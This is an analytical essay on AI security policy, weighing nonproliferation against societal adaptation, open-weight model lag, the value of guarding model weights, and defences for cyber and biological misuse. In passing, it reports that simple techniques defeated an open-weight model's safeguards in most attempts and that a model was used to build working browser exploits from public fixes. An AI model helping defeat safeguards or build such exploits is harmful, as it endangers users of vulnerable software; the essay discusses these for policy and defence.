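Some writers want governments to stop dangerous AI abilities from spreading, a policy they call nonproliferation, as with nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed tracking advanced chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models to keep terrorists from using AI in attacks. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts most of their premises, including that AI could help someone attack a power grid or release a new disease, and that existing defences are not good enough. But she thinks trying to restrict such abilities indefinitely would fail and would damage people's freedom.

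Her reason is that the best model costs more to train each year, while any given level of performance quickly becomes cheaper to match. A policy can aim at the best models of the day, which Toner calls a *frontier target*, or at one particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, which she calls a *fixed-capability target*. Controls on huge computing clusters may keep working for frontier targets. For a fixed capability, regulators have to watch more and more machines, because a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

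Toner would therefore treat the delay as an *adaptation buffer*, the time between the first demonstration of an ability and its wide availability. During the buffer, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do. They could teach operators of power and water systems about the coming attacks, build the newest models into defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover. Against biological attacks, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and build spare vaccine manufacturing capacity. Toner calls these examples a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

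Developers can lengthen the buffer by spotting an ability sooner, for instance by testing how much a model helps novices, and by delaying its spread. Toner supports keeping the newest models private for months or years, so her strategy includes preventing theft to gain time. She admits that the time may still be too short.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to decide what to do with the time. They trace harm through five steps: somebody develops an ability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Security for weights acts on the second step. The framework is mainly about the other three:

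- *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or riskier for the person attempting it.
- *Defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed.
- *Remedy* limits the damage after it has succeeded.

In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AI to attack a country's critical infrastructure. Avoidance would include international agreements to trace and prosecute the attackers, and better detection of intruders in the systems that run the infrastructure. For defence, operators would use AI to find and patch flaws first, and warn one another about attacks. For remedy, hospitals would have backup power, engineers would have rehearsed restarting the grid, and a compensation scheme would spread the losses. These measures work the same way whether the group stole its model, downloaded it or tricked a hosted one into helping.

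Suppose such attacks would cause $10 billion of damage, and avoidance, defence and remedy each remove 30% of the damage that remains. The damage falls to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × $10 billion, or about $3.4 billion. Better weight security that removed another 30% would then save about $1 billion, compared with $3 billion without the other measures. Prevention still reduces damage when combined with adaptation, but a well-prepared society gains less from each improvement in secrecy.

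Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI models, and give theft as one reason those controls are not enough. They compare adaptation to climate policy, where by one estimate 27% of spending goes to adapting to warming rather than preventing it. They don't claim that their example measures are the best ones or would be enough. They also point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, which is a discouraging precedent because the buffer may last only months.

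### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against relying on secrecy

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner and want policymakers to reject nonproliferation and build resilience. Resilience means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does, and they say a resilient society should withstand shocks such as the theft of a private model's weights. A strategy that relies on a few companies keeping a secret can fail all at once, and they think it also diverts attention from defences closer to the likely targets. Concentrating AI in a few companies also means that a flaw in one model affects every product built on it. Worms in the 2000s exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the same way.

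Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from software security. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe fuzzers, programs that find bugs by feeding other programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and for years fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person could match. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because a program's own developers have better access to it than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

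The same essay calls a government intervention more "extraordinary" if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens people other than those who do the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the more justification it needs. The essay predicts that nonproliferation will become more extraordinary over time. Because rivals catch up within months, a government determined to stop the spread would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and eventually what researchers may publish.

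This is a strong argument against licensing research or banning open models, but a much weaker one against guarding weights. A company that secures its own servers doesn't stop anyone else from publishing. A mandatory security standard has the first two features, since it applies before any harm occurs and binds the developer instead of the thief, but a legislature can pass it in the ordinary way without restricting open models. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run. Someone could accept nearly all of their argument and still want weights to be very hard to steal.

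They admit that governments have neglected resilience because it needs money, new laws and cooperation among many agencies, and they don't think the US federal government is good at any of this. This is a problem for their position, because if nobody strengthens the hospitals and power grids, secrecy may be most of the protection there is. It is equally a problem for advocates of secrecy, because nobody would be using the time it gains to prepare.

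### How far behind open-weight models are

How long secrecy helps depends on how soon anyone can download an equally good model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Most other estimates of the lag are longer. The research group Epoch AI found that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. In April, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's general ability was similar to that of a closed model from the previous December, but its hacking ability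 was similar to that of one from February.

Hacking is the skill that matters most for many kinds of misuse, and estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in it also vary. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from separate tests of particular skills, and the seven-month figure comes from attacks on whole simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a different index and a newer model.

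Part of the disagreement comes from which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an older comparison using 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private-test figure may be more accurate. Six months is a reasonable rough estimate of the lag, but three months and ten months are both possible.

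These measurements usually start when a closed model becomes available to customers. As Raschka notes, developers may have had equally good private models earlier, and a thief could steal one of those. If a developer uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open equivalent appears three months after that release, a thief who copied the weights on the first day of internal use would be seven months ahead of everyone who waited for the open model.

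### A simple model of exclusive time

The following model is illustrative, and its theft rates are invented. Suppose that rivals will reach a new ability on their own after T years. Until then, thieves succeed at a constant rate of h per year. The developer's exclusive time ends with the first theft or at T, whichever comes sooner. The chance that no theft has happened by time t is e^(−ht), and adding this up from 0 to T gives the expected exclusive time:

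(1 − e^(−hT)) / h

Thieves would succeed about once every two years on average with h = 0.5, and about once every ten years with h = 0.1.

| | T = half a year | T = three years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected exclusive time, h = 0.5 | 161 days | 1.55 years |
| Expected exclusive time, h = 0.1 | 178 days | 2.59 years |
| Gain from better security | 17 days | 1.04 years |
| Chance of theft before T, h = 0.5 | 22% | 78% |
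| Chance of theft before T, h = 0.1 | 5% | 26% |

The same improvement in security adds 17 days when rivals are half a year behind and about a year when they are three years behind. With the shorter lag, most models reach T without a theft even under weak security, and a theft halfway through takes away only three months. With the longer lag, a theft is more likely and takes away more time. For short lags, the gain grows roughly with the square of the lag T, so doubling the lag roughly quadruples the gain. At Raschka's lag of 93 days, better security would add less than five days.

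Preventing theft delays others the longest when a model's abilities are hard to reproduce. If open-weight models stay a few months behind, it delays criminals very little, because they can soon download something similar.

But the formula leaves out who the thief is. A gang that posts the weights online gives them to everyone at once, whereas an intelligence service may keep its copy secret, so criminals still have to wait. A government that used the model for one devastating attack wouldn't need it for long. In that case, cutting the chance of theft from 22% to 5% matters far more than the 17 days.

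T also differs between adversaries. For a criminal gang, it is the wait for an open model. It could be much longer for a state with enough chips to run a leading model but not to train one. Better security may also lengthen T, because rivals would catch up more slowly if they couldn't steal training methods or distil the model. T is fixed in the formula, so the formula understates what a broad security programme could achieve.

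The formula also considers only one model. An intruder who stayed inside a developer's network could copy each new model as it was finished and so stay level with the leader. Staying level is a frontier target in Toner's sense, and she explicitly says her argument does not cover those. A rival may gain the ability to hack a particular system within months, with or without theft, but whether it permanently shares an American company's lead depends a good deal on that company's security.

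### The case for much stronger security

Adaptation also requires the weights to stay secret for a while. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software after the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete exploits without human help. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Defenders had therefore had a head start of about four months. If a thief had posted Mythos online in its first week, that head start would have ended before most of the flaws had been found, let alone fixed.

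A developer has less reason to prevent theft than the public does, because it bears only part of the harm. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) adds that competition weakens the incentive further. A company may see security as slowing it down, and be less willing to pay for it if it thinks its competitors aren't doing so. Developers have valuable property to protect, and several have published security commitments, but nobody can compel them to keep a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive.

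Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and held 17 interviews with people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They set out four ways to promote security:

| Approach | Whom it covers | Security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
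| Approval for federal use | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that join | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to take part | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgement, since no such regime for AI existed for them to measure. They think strict government standards may be warranted if policymakers believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter ones if policymakers take a more measured view. They also warn that heavy requirements could shut out small companies or slow American developers relative to Chinese ones.

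Only the first approach seems likely to make much difference against the most capable states. A company could avoid the others by turning down federal business or staying out of an industry scheme, and its weights would be as exposed as before. Reaching RAND's highest security levels also takes help that companies can't buy. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government share intelligence with developers, test their defences by attacking them as a foreign intelligence service would, and help them vet staff.

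Under the government standards, however, developers would submit security plans and quarterly risk reports to a new institute in the Commerce Department. Those filings would be an even better target for thieves than CISA's files on chemical plants, which belonged to one of the seven regimes in the study. The proposal also includes in-person inspections, which could replace the most sensitive filings.

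### Whether assuming breach excuses weak security

A developer that hears everyone say theft is inevitable may decide that expensive security is pointless. Economists call this moral hazard, where people take less care because somebody else will bear the consequences. The usual reply is that zero-trust network security, which assumes an intruder is already inside, adds internal controls while keeping the defences meant to stop intruders from getting in.

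That reply is right about networks but only partly answers the objection for AI. A bank pays for both its firewall and its network segmentation, and it suffers if either fails. With AI, the developer pays to guard the weights, while hospitals, software makers and taxpayers pay for most of the preparation.

Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and that $300 million of extra security would cut the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The security is worth $1 billion to society but only $100 million to the developer, so the developer won't buy it. Now suppose better defences cut the harm a theft would do to everyone else to $4 billion. The security is still worth $500 million to society, more than it costs. If defences cut that harm to $1 billion, the security would be worth only $200 million to society, and the developer would be right not to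 buy it.

Good defences can therefore justify somewhat weaker security, but only once they are in place. A regulator can set the security standard separately from these defences and refuse to accept "somebody would have stolen it anyway" as an excuse after a theft. It could also make large developers help pay for the defences, in proportion to how dangerous their models would be if stolen.

### Whether the assumption makes itself true

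Predicting theft could also lead people to act in ways that bring it about. Security staff may grow tired and stop caring, as the NSA warns. If a developer expects the weights to get out anyway, it may publish a model it would otherwise have kept private. A company that expects a rival to have its model within months may rush to use the model before its safeguards are ready.

Preparation can also discourage theft. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish deterring people by threatening punishment from deterring them by making an action harder, and preparation works in the second way. A stolen model is worth less to a criminal if software makers have already fixed the flaws it would find. This deters only thieves who want to attack the prepared targets, not a foreign laboratory that wants the model for its own research.

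The danger of rushing is harder to address, because it comes from believing that weights will leak, and that belief may be correct. It helps to use the assumption to test rules rather than to predict a leak. A government can plan for the loss of a model's weights, as it plans for a war it hopes to avoid, and still punish the thieves. But a developer who expects a theft next month will still feel pressure to move first, and probably only better security would relieve that pressure.

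### Patching software and preparing for disease

The most serious objection to relying on adaptation is that it may be impossible to build an adequate defence against some abilities in time. This is a bigger problem for biology than for hacking. A software maker can write one fix, with help from an AI model, and send it to every user. Protecting people from a new disease requires developing, testing, manufacturing and distributing a vaccine.

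Even patching is slower than it looks. Mozilla publishes fixes for its Firefox browser before the updates reach its 200 million users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to work backwards from these fixes to the original flaws. They built working attacks on six recent releases before users had the update, for about $1,000 each. Just loading a web page could let an attacker read the files on a victim's computer. Every flaw that defenders fix in public can therefore help attackers for a short time, and for much longer at a hospital that updates its machines once a year. Software makers could shorten the delay by publishing the fix and the update together, though this is harder for projects whose code is always public.

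Some defences against biological attacks are quick too. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments could require better screening of DNA orders and track dangerous materials without waiting for a new vaccine. These measures make an attack harder, but they do little for people once a disease is spreading. To protect people at that stage, Toner wants vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, but researchers have been trying to make a universal flu vaccine for many years.

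In the exclusive-time model, the benefit of better security depends on how long the defence takes and how far behind rivals are. Suppose defenders succeed only if they finish before anyone else gets the ability. If patching takes three months and rivals are half a year behind, better security raises the chance of finishing in time from 88% to 98%. If a biological defence takes three years, better security raises the chance from 22% to 74% when rivals are three years behind, but the chance is zero at either level of security when they are half a year behind.

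So for biology, guarding weights is very valuable, but only if something also stops other developers from publishing models with the same ability in the meantime. Filtering dangerous biology out of training data might do this, at least for models whose developers intend to publish them. Narayanan and Kapoor would object, because they count removing dual-use abilities from models as nonproliferation and think such measures, with limited exceptions, reduce resilience in the long run. Dangerous virology looks like a good case for an exception, since the defences take long to build.

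In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner thought the buffer for that ability had already begun. If she was right, governments have had most of two years, which is long enough to require DNA screening but probably not to develop and stockpile vaccines. If the defences against an ability would take longer than any plausible buffer, perfect security at one company would only postpone the problem. Developers would have to avoid building the ability, or agree not to release it, until the defences were ready.
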